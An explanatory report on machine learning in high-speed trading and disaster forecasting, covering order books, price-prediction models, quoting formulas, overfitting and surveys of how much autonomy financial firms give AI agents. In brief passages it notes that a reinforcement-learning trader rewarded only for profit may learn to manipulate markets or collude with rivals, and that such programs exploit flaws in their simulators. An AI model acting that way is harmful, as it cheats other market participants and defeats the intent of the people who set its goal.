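# How far machine learning is trusted in high-speed trading and natural disaster forecasting

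## What it means to trust an automated trader or forecaster

In high-speed trading, computer programs that react within a fraction of a second buy and sell shares, futures and other financial contracts. Natural disaster forecasting predicts hurricanes, floods and other hazards early enough for people to escape or limit the damage. Both fields relied on computers long before the current interest in artificial intelligence, and both now also use learned models, which are programs fitted to data rather than built from hand-written rules. Giving such a model too much authority can lose a trading firm money in seconds or leave a town without warning of a disaster.

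### Exchanges, order books and market makers

An exchange is a marketplace, today almost always a set of computers, that matches people who want to buy a share with people who want to sell it. Traders send orders to it. An order can carry a price limit, such as "buy 300 shares, but pay no more than €10.00 each", and if nobody will trade at that price the order waits. The exchange keeps the waiting orders in an order book, sorted by price. A very small book for an invented share might look like this:

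| Offer | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | €10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | €10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | €10.00 | 300 |
| Buy | €9.99 | 400 |
| Buy | €9.98 | 600 |

The best buyer will pay €10.00 and the cheapest seller wants €10.02, so no trade happens until someone accepts the other side's price. If a new buyer wants 300 shares immediately at any price, the exchange fills the order with the 200 shares available at €10.02 and another 100 at €10.03, for a total of €3,007. The purchase raises the lowest price on offer by a cent, to €10.03. Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much, and this order book has very little.

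Many of the waiting orders in a real book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker that placed both the €10.00 and €10.02 offers above would earn €2 each time it bought 100 shares from one trader and sold 100 to another. But it can lose money when its prices are out of date. If bad news cuts the share's value to €9.90 before the market maker withdraws its offer to buy, a quicker trader can sell it 300 shares at €10.00. The market maker then loses €30, the equivalent of fifteen of those €2 gains. Market makers therefore pay a great deal for speed, and so do the traders who hope to exploit their out-of-date prices.

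### Three labels that people confuse

Algorithmic trading is the widest of the terms. The handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British markets, defines it as trading in which a computer determines things like the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. The wording comes from MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, a program that sets just one of these parameters is enough, even if a trader has to approve the order before it leaves the firm. On that reading, most professional trading is now algorithmic.

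Many such programs only carry out a decision to buy or sell. When a pension fund decides to buy a large block of shares, for example, an execution algorithm splits the order into small pieces so that the fund's buying does not drive up the price. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, by the Dutch conduct regulator AFM, distinguishes execution algorithms from trading algorithms, which also decide whether to buy or sell.

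High-frequency trading (HFT) is algorithmic trading that sends and cancels orders within microseconds to milliseconds and holds positions briefly. The legal test, in the FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* entry, has three parts: equipment built to cut delay (such as servers kept in the same building as the exchange's), orders that the system generates with no human intervention in each one, and a high rate of messages during the day. HFT's share of the market depends on how it is measured. ESMA sampled 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013, according to the law firm CMS in *ESMA* (2014). Firms that specialise in HFT accounted for 24% of the value traded and 58% of orders, according to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*. Including fast trading by banks and others raised the figures to 43% and 76%. The share of orders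 is much higher than the share of value because fast traders cancel so many of their orders. These figures are old and cover only Europe.

An HFT program may contain no machine learning, while a slow fund may rely on it heavily. The AFM gives the example of a program with one instruction, which is to buy if the price will be higher a second from now. The prediction could come from a rule written by experienced traders, for instance that a price which has risen more than 1% in ten seconds will keep rising, or from a statistical model with a thousand inputs, fitted to past data. The instruction to buy is the same in both versions.

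An AI agent is a different kind of system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. It might read company reports and draft a trading idea, rather than quote prices every few microseconds. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that the use of AI in autonomous trading is still limited (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). "AI adoption" in a finance headline may refer to any of these systems, or to a chatbot that summarises emails.

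### How a forecast becomes an action

A disaster forecast goes through more stages than a trade does. It begins with measurements from satellites, weather balloons, buoys and, for hurricanes, aircraft that fly into the storm. Computer models use those measurements to predict the weather over the coming days. Physics-based models solve equations of motion and heat, while AI models use patterns in past weather. Forecasting centres often run a model many times from slightly different starting points. The resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, gives a sense of the range of possible outcomes.

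A forecaster then takes over at the US National Hurricane Center. The Center's page *NHC Track and Intensity Models* describes a six-hour cycle. When a cycle starts at 12:00 Universal Time, the official forecast is released at 15:00. The main American physics-based model, the Global Forecast System, does not finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00, an hour too late. Forecasters instead take the 06:00 run and shift it so that its six-hour prediction matches the storm's observed position and strength at 12:00. They consider the result alongside the other models and their own experience. According to the Center, official forecasts have smaller errors on average than any individual model.

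The Center issues a hurricane warning when it forecasts winds of at least 74 miles an hour in a given area. It aims to issue the warning 36 hours before weaker winds begin to make outdoor preparation difficult. State and local officials decide whether to order an evacuation, and each household decides whether to go.

This last decision depends on the odds as well as on the most likely track. Suppose leaving costs a family $500, and staying through a direct hit would cost it $20,000 that leaving would have saved. Then leaving is worthwhile, on average, once the chance of a hit exceeds 500/20,000, or 2.5%. A family that leaves whenever the chance is 2.5% will leave for nothing 39 times out of 40, and will probably come to think poorly of forecasts. Even when the model is excellent, the chain can fail at the end because the warning came late or people had stopped listening.

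### Three degrees of authority

People say they trust a system for all sorts of reasons, and what they say is a poor guide to what they would let it do. A better measure is the authority that an institution actually hands over. It comes in three degrees:

1. The system advises a person, who decides.
2. The system acts while a person watches and can stop it.
3. The system acts with nobody watching.

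A firm can choose to trust a system more with some tasks than with others. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Mills Review, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, describes much the same choice. Firms must decide whether a person approves an action beforehand, supervises as the work happens, or reviews only the exceptions. The review expects more automation for tasks that are easy to reverse.

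**Advice.** In trading, a clear example is a program that points out a share that looks cheap and leaves the trader to set the price, size and timing of any order. ESMA does not count this as algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. In forecasting, the National Hurricane Center uses learned models this way. It lists seven, including models from Google and the European weather centre ECMWF, among the guidance that its forecasters consult. This degree of trust is defined by what the system is permitted to do, so it still covers a forecaster who follows one model every time and in effect leaves the decision to it.

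The legal definition of algorithmic trading does not quite match the distinction between programs that advise and programs that decide. If a program fills in an order and a trader must press a button to send it, the program only advises and the trader decides, but ESMA still counts this as algorithmic trading. This is reasonable, since a wrong quantity does as much damage when a tired trader approves it as when nobody sees it.

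Some automated systems act on their own while people monitor them and can step in. A market-making program at a European firm, for example, places and cancels its own orders. The EU's technical rules for such firms, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), require the trader in charge and a separate risk function to monitor this activity in real time, under the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, an ability known as a kill switch. An example from forecasting is the Maeslant barrier, a pair of enormous gates that protects Rotterdam from the North Sea. Its computer starts closing the gates by itself when the forecast water level passes a set height, and staff on duty monitor the procedure and can take over. The barrier's decision rule is fixed, which shows that a program can have the authority to act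 without machine learning, and can even have more of it than the newest learned model.

Some automated systems act with nobody watching. In earthquake early warning in Japan and on the US west coast, sensors pick up the first, weaker waves, a program estimates how strong the shaking will be, and phones receive an alert without a person approving it, because the damaging waves may be only seconds behind. Trading is harder to classify. European rules forbid regulated firms to leave their algorithms unmonitored while they send orders, though a private investor may well leave a trading bot running overnight on a cryptocurrency exchange. Even at a monitored firm, no person can inspect an order that exists for a few hundred microseconds. The person supervising a high-frequency trading program sees totals, positions and alarms, so nearly everything the program does goes unwatched.

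### Speed, feedback and loss

The AFM found that Dutch trading models use order-book signals from periods as short as the last microsecond. A hurricane forecaster has three hours, and the storm may be a week away. That is enough time to compare a learned model with a dozen others and work out why its forecast differs. A trading firm has to do its thinking beforehand, when it tests the program and sets its limits. This contrast holds for weather forecasting but not for earthquake alerts, which leave no more time for deliberation than a fast market does.

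Feedback matters at least as much but gets less attention. The buyer of 300 shares in the example pushed the price up by a cent. Other programs may react to that change, and their reactions can reinforce one another until they produce a flash crash, a steep fall that largely reverses within minutes. A hurricane forecast, by contrast, doesn't affect the storm's path or winds, although a warning changes what people do and therefore how much damage the storm causes.

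A forecasting model is much easier to check than a trading program. A weather service can run a new model on past storms and compare its predicted tracks with the real ones. A trading firm can replay last year's order book, but the new program was not trading in that market, so the replay cannot show how others would have responded to it. Some of them might try to manipulate it. The AFM points out that anyone who deliberately disturbs the order book, for example with offers they mean to cancel, can steer the programs that learn from it. Nobody can alter a hurricane to mislead a forecasting model. A record of good performance is therefore stronger evidence in forecasting than in trading, even if the two records are equally long.

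When an automated trader makes an error, the trading firm usually bears the first part of the loss. The market maker above, for example, lost €30 to a quicker trader when it bought at a stale price. Outsiders lose money if the error moves the whole market while they are selling. In forecasting, the public bears nearly all of the loss, through a storm that arrives without warning or a needless evacuation. A trading firm has a reason for caution because its own money is at risk, but the prospect of profit also gives it a reason to hand more decisions to the machine. A weather service has neither incentive in the same form.

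### The accountability gap

An accountability gap occurs when an automated system causes harm and no person or body can fairly or legally be held to account for it. The argument that learning machines create such gaps goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

Matthias starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could sufficiently control. This works well for an ordinary machine because the manual describes what it will do. The operator is responsible for using it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently. This division of responsibility fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because neither of them can predict its behaviour. Matthias adds that some machines are too fast for people to control in real time, which fits HFT well, although his own examples are lifts and nuclear power plants. Society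 already accepts some accidents as nobody's fault and shares the cost, but he worries that learning machines will keep adding to them.

One can object that somebody chose to switch the machine on. Matthias allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly warning of its dangers, but he treats this as a separate issue. In trading, it seems closer to the main issue. The firm picks the program, sets its limits and controls the kill switch, and ESMA regards it as fully and solely responsible for compliance, even if it bought the algorithm from someone else. The firm therefore answers to the supervisor. Legal liability to investors is a harder question, such as whether someone who sold at the bottom of a crash can recover any losses.

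A named service issues hurricane forecasts after a person has weighed the models, so the loss of control that troubles Matthias is much smaller than with an alert that no one approved. But probabilities raise a separate difficulty, because a forecast that gave a town a 2.5% chance of a direct hit may have been sound even if the hurricane then hit the town and caused losses there.

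## How machine learning is used in high-speed trading

A market-making program repeats the same few steps each time the order book changes, often many thousands of times a day. Machine learning is usually used for one of these steps, forecasting the price, and programmers write most of the others by hand.

### From market data to an order

Suppose a new order has just brought the invented share's order book to the state shown earlier, with buyers wanting 300 shares at €10.00 and sellers offering 200 at €10.02. The program then goes through six steps:

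| Step | What the program does | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Receives the exchange's message and updates its own copy of the order book | Programmers |
| Features | Turns the order book into numbers, such as the ratio of buying to selling interest | Mostly programmers, though some networks find their own |
| Prediction | Estimates where the price will be a moment later | Fitted to past data |
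| Quoting or execution rule | Chooses a price and quantity | Mostly programmers, using some fitted inputs |
| Risk check | Compares the order with the firm's limits and blocks it if it breaks one | Programmers and risk managers |
| Order | Sends, changes or cancels an order at the exchange | Programmers |

The AFM's 2022 investigation found that Dutch high-frequency firms used machine learning to make forecasts, but programmers wrote the rules for acting on them. The models had hundreds or even thousands of features, many of them the same quantity measured over slightly different periods. The program could respond to a forecast only by sending, changing or cancelling an order.

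*AI in Trading* (2026), a more recent industry review by FMSB, a standards body for wholesale markets, similarly reports that firms most often use AI in small modules that forecast prices or measure liquidity, and that the risk checks sit outside the AI. The review is based on discussions with FMSB's members, who have an interest in describing their systems as well controlled.

### Predicting the price from the order book

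One of the simplest useful features is queue imbalance. It compares the number of shares wanted at the best buying price, Qb, with the number on offer at the best selling price, Qa:

I = (Qb − Qa) / (Qb + Qa)

The result lies between −1 and +1. For the invented share it is (300 − 200) / (300 + 200), or 0.2. A positive value means the selling queue is shorter, so it takes fewer purchases to use it up and push the price higher. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) reports a strong positive correlation between the imbalance and the price move over the next 50 trades. According to earlier research cited in *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026), fast traders tend to trade when the imbalance is large and the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, is narrow.

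A learned model turns the imbalance into a probability. Logistic regression, which *Deep Learning for Limit Order Books* (2016) names as a typical choice of financial firms, uses this formula:

Probability of a rise = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bI))

Training finds the values of a and b that best fit past data. If a is 0 and b is 2, an imbalance of 0.2 means a 60% chance that the next move is upwards. A model with a thousand features has a thousand terms in place of the single bI.

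A 60% chance that a price will rise may be too small to trade on. Suppose the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is about to move one cent, up or down. The expected rise is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 cents a share. But a trader who buys at €10.02 and later sells at the best buying price also pays the spread, the two-cent gap between the two prices, and so loses 1.8 cents a share on average. A market maker earns the spread and can use the same forecast to raise its selling price before a rise, so a weak forecast is much more valuable to a market maker than to a trader who pays the spread.

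Order-flow imbalance (OFI) adds up changes in the buying and selling queues over a period, whereas queue imbalance describes the order book at one moment. Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov (2010), in *The Price Impact of Order Book Events*, count anything that lengthens the buying queue or shortens the selling queue as positive, and the reverse as negative. Suppose that in ten seconds traders add 400 shares to the buying queue and cancel 100, while incoming sell orders fill another 200, so the queue grows by 100. Over the same ten seconds, traders add 100 shares to the selling queue and incoming buy orders fill 300, so that queue shrinks by 200. The OFI is 100 + 200 = 300.

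In a simplified order book with D shares waiting at every price, the midpoint then moves by

ΔP = OFI / 2D

measured in ticks, the smallest price step, which here is one cent. With 500 shares at each price, an OFI of 300 lifts the midpoint by 0.3 cents. With only 150 shares at each price, it lifts it by a full cent. Real order books are messier, so Cont and colleagues fitted the relation ΔP = β × OFI + error to 50 randomly chosen large American shares in April 2010. The coefficient β was larger when the order book was thin, as the simple version implies. On average, this single variable explained 65% of the variation in price changes over ten-second intervals.

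Part of that fit is built in, because an order that moves the price also counts towards the OFI. When the researchers left such orders out for some of the shares, the figure fell to between 35% and 60%, which is still high for one variable. Timing is a greater obstacle for traders, because the OFI explains the price change over the same ten seconds, and the price has already moved by the time anyone can calculate it. The OFI is also little help in predicting the next ten seconds, since in this data one interval's OFI was only weakly related to the next. To be useful for forecasting, it has to be applied over much shorter periods.

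### What deep networks add

A deep network passes its inputs through several layers of fitted calculations, so it can find combinations of features that no programmer thought of. Researchers usually train it to classify the next price move as up, down or flat. They grade it with an F1 score, which for rises combines the share of predicted rises that occur with the share of actual rises that the model predicts. If the three classes are equally common, random guessing gets an average F1 score of about 0.33 across them, and a perfect model gets 1.

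Deep networks score very well on the field's standard benchmark, which covers ten trading days of five Finnish shares in June 2010. *TLOB* (Berti and Kasneci, 2025) reports that, at the shortest forecast horizon, a method that combines many decision trees scored 0.62 and the paper's own deep network scored 0.82. At the longest horizon the network reached 0.93. On Tesla shares from January 2015, however, it scored 0.60 at the shortest horizon and 0.40 at the longest. Berti and Kasneci suggest that the Finnish shares are easier to predict because they trade less and the data is older. Years of tuning models on the same ten days may also have raised the scores. Oddly, scores on the benchmark rise as the forecast reaches further ahead, whereas they fell for Tesla, Intel and Bitcoin.

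A newer comparison shows that a larger network may bring little benefit. In *Event History Over Scale*, Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues (2026) tested several networks on 2024 data for Apple, among others. The scores below are for forecasts about half a second ahead, and the times were measured on one laptop processor. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Network | Parameters | Typical time per forecast | Score on Apple |
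|---|---|---|---|
| BiNCTABL | 11,400 | 0.19 milliseconds | 0.652 |
| TLOB, small version | 7,206 | 0.30 milliseconds | 0.656 |
| MBOFormer | 7,203 | 0.48 milliseconds | 0.665 |
| TLOB, large version | 1.2 million | 2.46 milliseconds | 0.653 |
| MLPLOB | 3.1 million | 3.90 milliseconds | 0.657 |

MBOFormer, the researchers' own design, scored highest and had the fewest parameters. It receives each of the last 128 orders, cancellations and trades, while the others mainly use snapshots of the order book taken after every tenth change. So the detail of the data seems to matter more than the size of the network, although the differences in score are tiny. For Bank of America shares, the best network of the new type led by only 0.002. At a horizon ten times as long, the best score for Apple fell to 0.40, not far above guessing. Even these scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers set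 the threshold for a rise or fall using price changes from the whole test period, which a live system could not know in advance.

For American shares, both studies compared deep networks only with one another, so neither measured how much better a deep network would do than a good logistic regression on the same data.

Trading costs take away much of the forecasts' remaining value. Berti and Kasneci repeated their Tesla test, this time counting a move as a rise or fall only if it was larger than the average spread. Scores at the two horizons that allow a comparison fell from 0.43 to 0.41 and from 0.40 to 0.36. The problem is worse at shorter horizons, where the networks forecast best. There, 99% of Tesla's price moves and 99.99% of Intel's were smaller than the spread, so almost none were large enough to pay for the trade.

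*Deep limit order book forecasting* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a varied set of Nasdaq shares, and proposes grading models on how often they correctly forecast a complete transaction. Schaurecker and colleagues did not test profits. The published research therefore shows that deep networks can predict very short-term price moves, but not that a trader who pays the spread can make money from them. Firms that do make money this way have little reason to publish their methods.

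### Why the fastest models are small

Latency is the delay between receiving market data and acting on it. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, says that if the computation takes longer than the opportunity lasts, the action is useless however good the prediction was. Only the first trader to reach a market maker's out-of-date offer gets the bargain. MBOFormer's 0.48 milliseconds is quick for a neural network, but a rival that needs ten microseconds would be 48 times faster.

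The number of parameters is only a rough guide to a model's speed. Hedges (2026) found in *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction* that the best achievable error falls along a fairly predictable curve as models do more calculation, but that their running times follow no such pattern. One model based on decision trees needed 23 times as many operations as another but ran about 15 times faster, because its software used the processor more efficiently. A firm's main constraint is time, and good engineering lets it fit more calculation into the same number of microseconds.

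Some developers run the model on network hardware. *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* (2026) describes a prototype that makes predictions within microseconds inside a network switch, a device that passes data between computers. In a hybrid version, the switch handled about 45% of the traffic and left the rest to a server, and the error rate changed by about 3% on average.

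A slower model can also inform a fast program without slowing it down. Tampere University's *AI-LOB* project offers price signals that it typically updates 10 to 100 times a second. A hand-written quoting rule can use the latest signal while reacting to every message from the exchange within microseconds.

### Setting the quotes

A market maker that has estimated the price still has to choose two prices of its own. If it has bought shares and the price falls before it can sell them, it loses money, so its quotes should depend on what it already holds. A model that Avellaneda and Stoikov published in 2008 is the usual starting point. It first works out a reservation price, r:

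r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the current midpoint, q is the number of shares the market maker holds, γ is its aversion to risk, σ is the volatility (how much the price tends to move) and T − t is the time left in the trading session. With s = 100, q = 2, γ = 0.1, σ = 2 and T − t = 1, the reservation price is 100 − 2 × 0.1 × 4 × 1 = €99.20. The market maker owns two shares that might lose value, so it values each share at 80 cents less than the midpoint.

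*Looking into informal currency markets as Limit Order Books* (2025) derives the formula from the two prices at which buying or selling one more share would leave the market maker exactly as well off as before, after accounting for risk. In this example, those prices are €99.00 for buying a third share and €99.40 for selling one of the two it holds. The reservation price is their average.

The second step sets the total spread between the market maker's quotes:

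Spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/κ)

The first term is 0.40, the gap between the two indifference prices. The second is the profit margin, which depends on κ, a measure of how quickly orders become less frequent as a quote moves away from the midpoint. *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) states the underlying assumption that orders arrive at a rate of A × e^(−κd) at a distance d from the midpoint, where A is a constant. With κ = 1.5, a market maker that moves a quote €1 further away loses 78% of its trades on that side. The margin is then 20 × ln(1.0667) = 1.29, and the total spread is 1.69.

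Half of that on each side of €99.20 gives a buying price, or bid, of about €98.35 and a selling price, or ask, of about €100.05. The ask is only five cents above the midpoint, while the bid is €1.65 below it. Under the model's assumptions, other traders will accept the ask about eleven times as often as the bid, so the market maker will probably soon be rid of its two shares. Changing one input at a time shows what each of them does:

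| Change | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| None | €98.35 | €100.05 |
| No shares held (q = 0) | €99.15 | €100.85 |
| Half the risk aversion (γ = 0.05) | €98.84 | €100.36 |
| Half the time left (T − t = 0.5) | €98.85 | €100.35 |
| Twice the volatility (σ = 4) | €95.35 | €98.25 |
| Trade dries up faster with distance (κ = 3) | €98.67 | €99.73 |

Volatility has the largest effect because the formula squares it. In the last two rows the ask is below the midpoint of €100 because the market maker is so keen to sell that it offers a discount. If someone else were bidding €99.90, an order to sell at €98.25 would trade with that bid immediately, which the formula doesn't account for. It also leaves out the minimum price step, the queue of earlier orders at the same price, order sizes and fees. A later version in *Dealing with the Inventory Risk* (2011) adds a limit on how many shares the market maker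 can hold.

The model achieves its main purpose, at least in simulations. *Dealer Strategies in Agent-Based Models* (2023) notes that the model's profits and final holdings varied less than those of a naive strategy. A firm can use machine learning to set the model's inputs. It can estimate σ and κ from recent data and replace the midpoint s with a learned forecast. If the forecast is ten cents above the midpoint, both quotes rise by ten cents. The formula remains hand-written, and anyone at the firm can check it.

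### Splitting a large order

An execution algorithm has to set how quickly to trade. Suppose a fund wants to sell 1,200 of the invented shares. If it sells them all at once, it gets €10.00 for 300, €9.99 for 400 and €9.98 for 500, a total of €11,986. If it sells 300 a minute and new buyers refill the queue at €10.00 each time, it gets €12,000. But if the price falls by a cent a minute, selling gradually brings in only €11,982.

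Reinforcement learning looks for a good compromise through trial and error. The program observes a situation (say, three minutes and 600 shares left), chooses an action (sell 300 now) and receives a reward (the money from the sale). In one common version, it keeps an estimate, Q, of how much money each action will eventually bring in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every trial:

New Q = old Q + α × (reward + best Q in the next situation − old Q)

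The number α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate for selling 300 shares now was €5,990. The sale brings in €3,000, and the program's best estimate for the remaining 300 shares is €2,996. Together, these give a value of €5,996. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the €6 difference, to €5,990.60. After many thousands of corrections, the program can pick the action with the highest estimate in each situation. When there are too many situations to list, a neural network can estimate the values instead.

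*Deep Learning for Limit Order Books* cites work from 2006 on reinforcement learning in trading. The AFM found no reinforcement learning in use at the firms it investigated in 2022, although most of them thought it promising. In 2026, FMSB included it in an illustrative case study of a currency dealer, where it helps to time orders and adjust the prices offered to clients. The dealer's ordinary limits on price, size and position still apply to its output.

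When a model only forecasts prices, a programmer writes the rules for trading on those forecasts. In reinforcement learning, the program learns how to act. The programmer supplies a list of permitted actions and a goal, but does not know in advance which action the program will choose. The choice of goal is critical because a program rewarded only for profit may learn to manipulate the market or collude with rivals.

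### What language models do

Firms mostly use language models before trading starts or for tasks removed from trading itself. In *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (International Monetary Fund, 2025), Lim, Singh and Stobo describe asset managers using language technology to draw signals from news, company filings and social media. They also expect generative AI to speed up the coding, testing and deployment of trading algorithms, but say firms have not yet built it into their core functions at scale.

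In FMSB's currency example, language models turn news, central bank data and analysts' reports into a measure of market mood. The dealer keeps this output several steps away from clients and trading venues because of latency. An order-book network with about 7,000 parameters took half a millisecond to run on a laptop, but a large language model has billions of parameters and must repeat its calculations for each word or part of a word it produces. Even on far better hardware, a trading opportunity will usually be gone before the answer is complete.

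A language model can still change how a fast program behaves. It might read a product recall notice and lower a company's mood score from 0.1 to −0.8, and a hand-written rule could then widen the quotes on that company's shares until the score recovers. A language model can also affect trading less visibly, through code it writes. If it writes part of a quoting program and the tests miss a mistake, that mistake runs at full speed in the fastest part of the system, even though the language model does not run there.

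### How trading models go wrong

A model can fail even without a software bug or a hostile trader, most commonly through overfitting, which means treating accidents in past data as lasting patterns. Firms judge new strategies partly by backtesting them, or applying them to historical prices. Suppose a firm backtests 1,000 worthless strategies over 20 trading days, and each has an even chance of making money on any given day. By luck alone, about 21 will make money on at least 15 days. If the firm looks only at those 21, it will wrongly conclude that they work.

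The usual defence is to test the model on later days that were not used to build it. Schaurecker and colleagues did this, but their test period for Apple was a single day, and they acknowledge that their results do not establish statistical significance across different periods. The defence also becomes weaker if a firm reuses the test, because adjusting a strategy until it passes in effect makes the test part of the training.

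Backtests can also use information that was not yet available at the time being simulated. *Agentic Trading* warns about order-book features that a live program would not have had in time. If calculating the imbalance takes half a millisecond, the backtest must use the order book as it stood half a millisecond earlier. A similar problem with language models is harder to remove. If a model's training text runs to the end of 2025, it includes reports on which companies did well in 2024, so a backtest on news from 2024 will make the model look better than it is.

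Even a real pattern may not last. Berti and Kasneci's network scored 0.67 on Intel shares on a day in 2012 and 0.60 on a day in 2015. They see the drop as a sign that markets have become harder to predict, because traders who exploit a pattern also weaken it. The explanation is plausible, but two days are weak evidence of a trend over three years.

Market conditions can also change within minutes. The Avellaneda–Stoikov model assumes that the price is as likely to rise as to fall. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) examines what happens when orders come mainly from one side. In its simulator, the price drifts by about 0.05 × (2p − 1) ticks per unit of time, where p is the share of incoming orders that are purchases. If p rises from 50% to 70%, the price climbs by about 17 ticks over a run of 844 time units. The market maker has been selling to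 those buyers, so it owes shares that are becoming more expensive. Regular retraining helps with slow changes, and the Dutch firms in the AFM's investigation updated their models regularly. But an update can also change how the program behaves, so earlier tests may no longer apply.

The last common failure is ignoring the trader's own effect on the price. In the earlier examples, a queue imbalance of 0.2 predicted an average gain of 0.2 cents a share. Buying 300 shares when 500 are waiting at each price raises the midpoint by 0.3 cents, which more than cancels the forecast gain. A backtest that fills the order at historical prices and leaves the market unchanged would still show a profit.

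*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) adds the effect of a strategy's own trades on prices to a simulator and tests a strategy that trades on a predictive signal. Larger holdings earned more up to a point, after which each extra trade pushed the price far enough to erode the signal's advantage, and total profit levelled off or fell. A live program can also fail to account for its own effect on prices, as a careless backtest does. FMSB describes a hypothetical market-making program that responds to a price rise caused by its own purchases by buying more, which pushes the price up again.

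Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to this problem because it will exploit whatever its simulator gets wrong. If the simulator refills the order book immediately after every trade, an execution program will learn to sell 300 shares at €10.00 four times within a second. In the real market, the first sale would fill the buy orders at that price, and the next 300 shares would sell for €9.99 each.

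## How much authority trading firms give to machine learning

Trading firms let small learned models influence thousands of orders a day without human approval, but very few financial firms expect to let AI agents place any trades. The best recent figures on agents come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026.

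### What British firms let their agents do

The survey drew responses from 196 firms, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and 86% of them used AI. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The percentages imply the approximate numbers of firms in the last column:

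| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms | Firms out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, but seek approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can run several kinds of agent. The last row represents about two firms, so two more would have doubled its share. In that row, a firm running fifty such agents counts the same as a firm running one.

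No more than 9% of firms, or about nine, expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. The most common agents help with office work and coding, so most of the 48 firms whose agents act within fixed rules probably don't let them trade.

The survey was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so firms that are keen on AI may have been more likely to take part. The answers are also self-reported.

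The mix of respondents is a bigger problem for the subject of trading. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), banks and insurers made up 87 of the 118 respondents. Its list of firm types includes asset managers, stockbrokers and exchanges, but not specialist firms that trade at high speed with their own money. If the 2026 sample was similar, its results are much more informative about banks than about high-frequency traders.

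A June 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, seems to contradict the 2% figure. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Much of the difference may come from what counts as autonomy. If it includes acting within fixed rules, between 46% and 70% of the British firms give their agents autonomy, depending on how far the last three rows of the table overlap. That is between 58% and 88% of the British firms that have agents, which is much closer to 93%.

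### Growth since 2024

The share of British respondents using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. The regulators caution against comparing these figures directly, because the survey's respondents and scope changed.

The 2024 survey also found that 2% of AI use cases made fully autonomous decisions, while the 2026 figure is that 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. Because one firm can have several use cases, the matching percentages are not evidence that autonomy stayed the same between 2024 and 2026.

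The kind of AI that firms use seems to have changed a great deal. In 2024 the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and accounted for 32% of use cases. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for 17%. By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. Foundation models and generative AI are not identical categories, but a change in labels is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Operations and IT, already the largest area of use, grew from about 22% to 31% of systems.

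Nearly half of the capital markets firms in a survey covered by *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) have generative AI in production. A bank's adoption figures can rise sharply without any change in who decides its trades, for example if it gives every employee a tool that drafts emails and every programmer one that writes code.

### Banks and hedge funds keep the decision

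According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), the *Financial Times* reported on 13 November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. "AI" here probably means agents and language models, not the small forecasting models inside ordinary trading programs. Big banks have run execution algorithms for years, and Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, also founded Citadel Securities, one of the largest automated market makers in American shares.

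Executives' public statements fit that reading. In October 2026, at a conference covered by Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, Citadel's interim technology chief, Andrew Janian, described strict controls that keep AI agents inside designated environments. Some of Citadel's investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that can research independently. But the firm encourages teams that study companies' businesses to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, and to form the investment case themselves. A Bridgewater partner said that keeping autonomous agents from exposing the firm to security or operational risks was still unsolved.

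JPMorgan tested eight AI agents on dividing money between types of investment, and they beat a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, as Almazora (2026) reports in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. This was a backtest, run on past market data, so the agents' training text may have included what happened next. The bank acknowledged the risks of crowded strategies, market manipulation and overconfidence in the agents' advice, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*.

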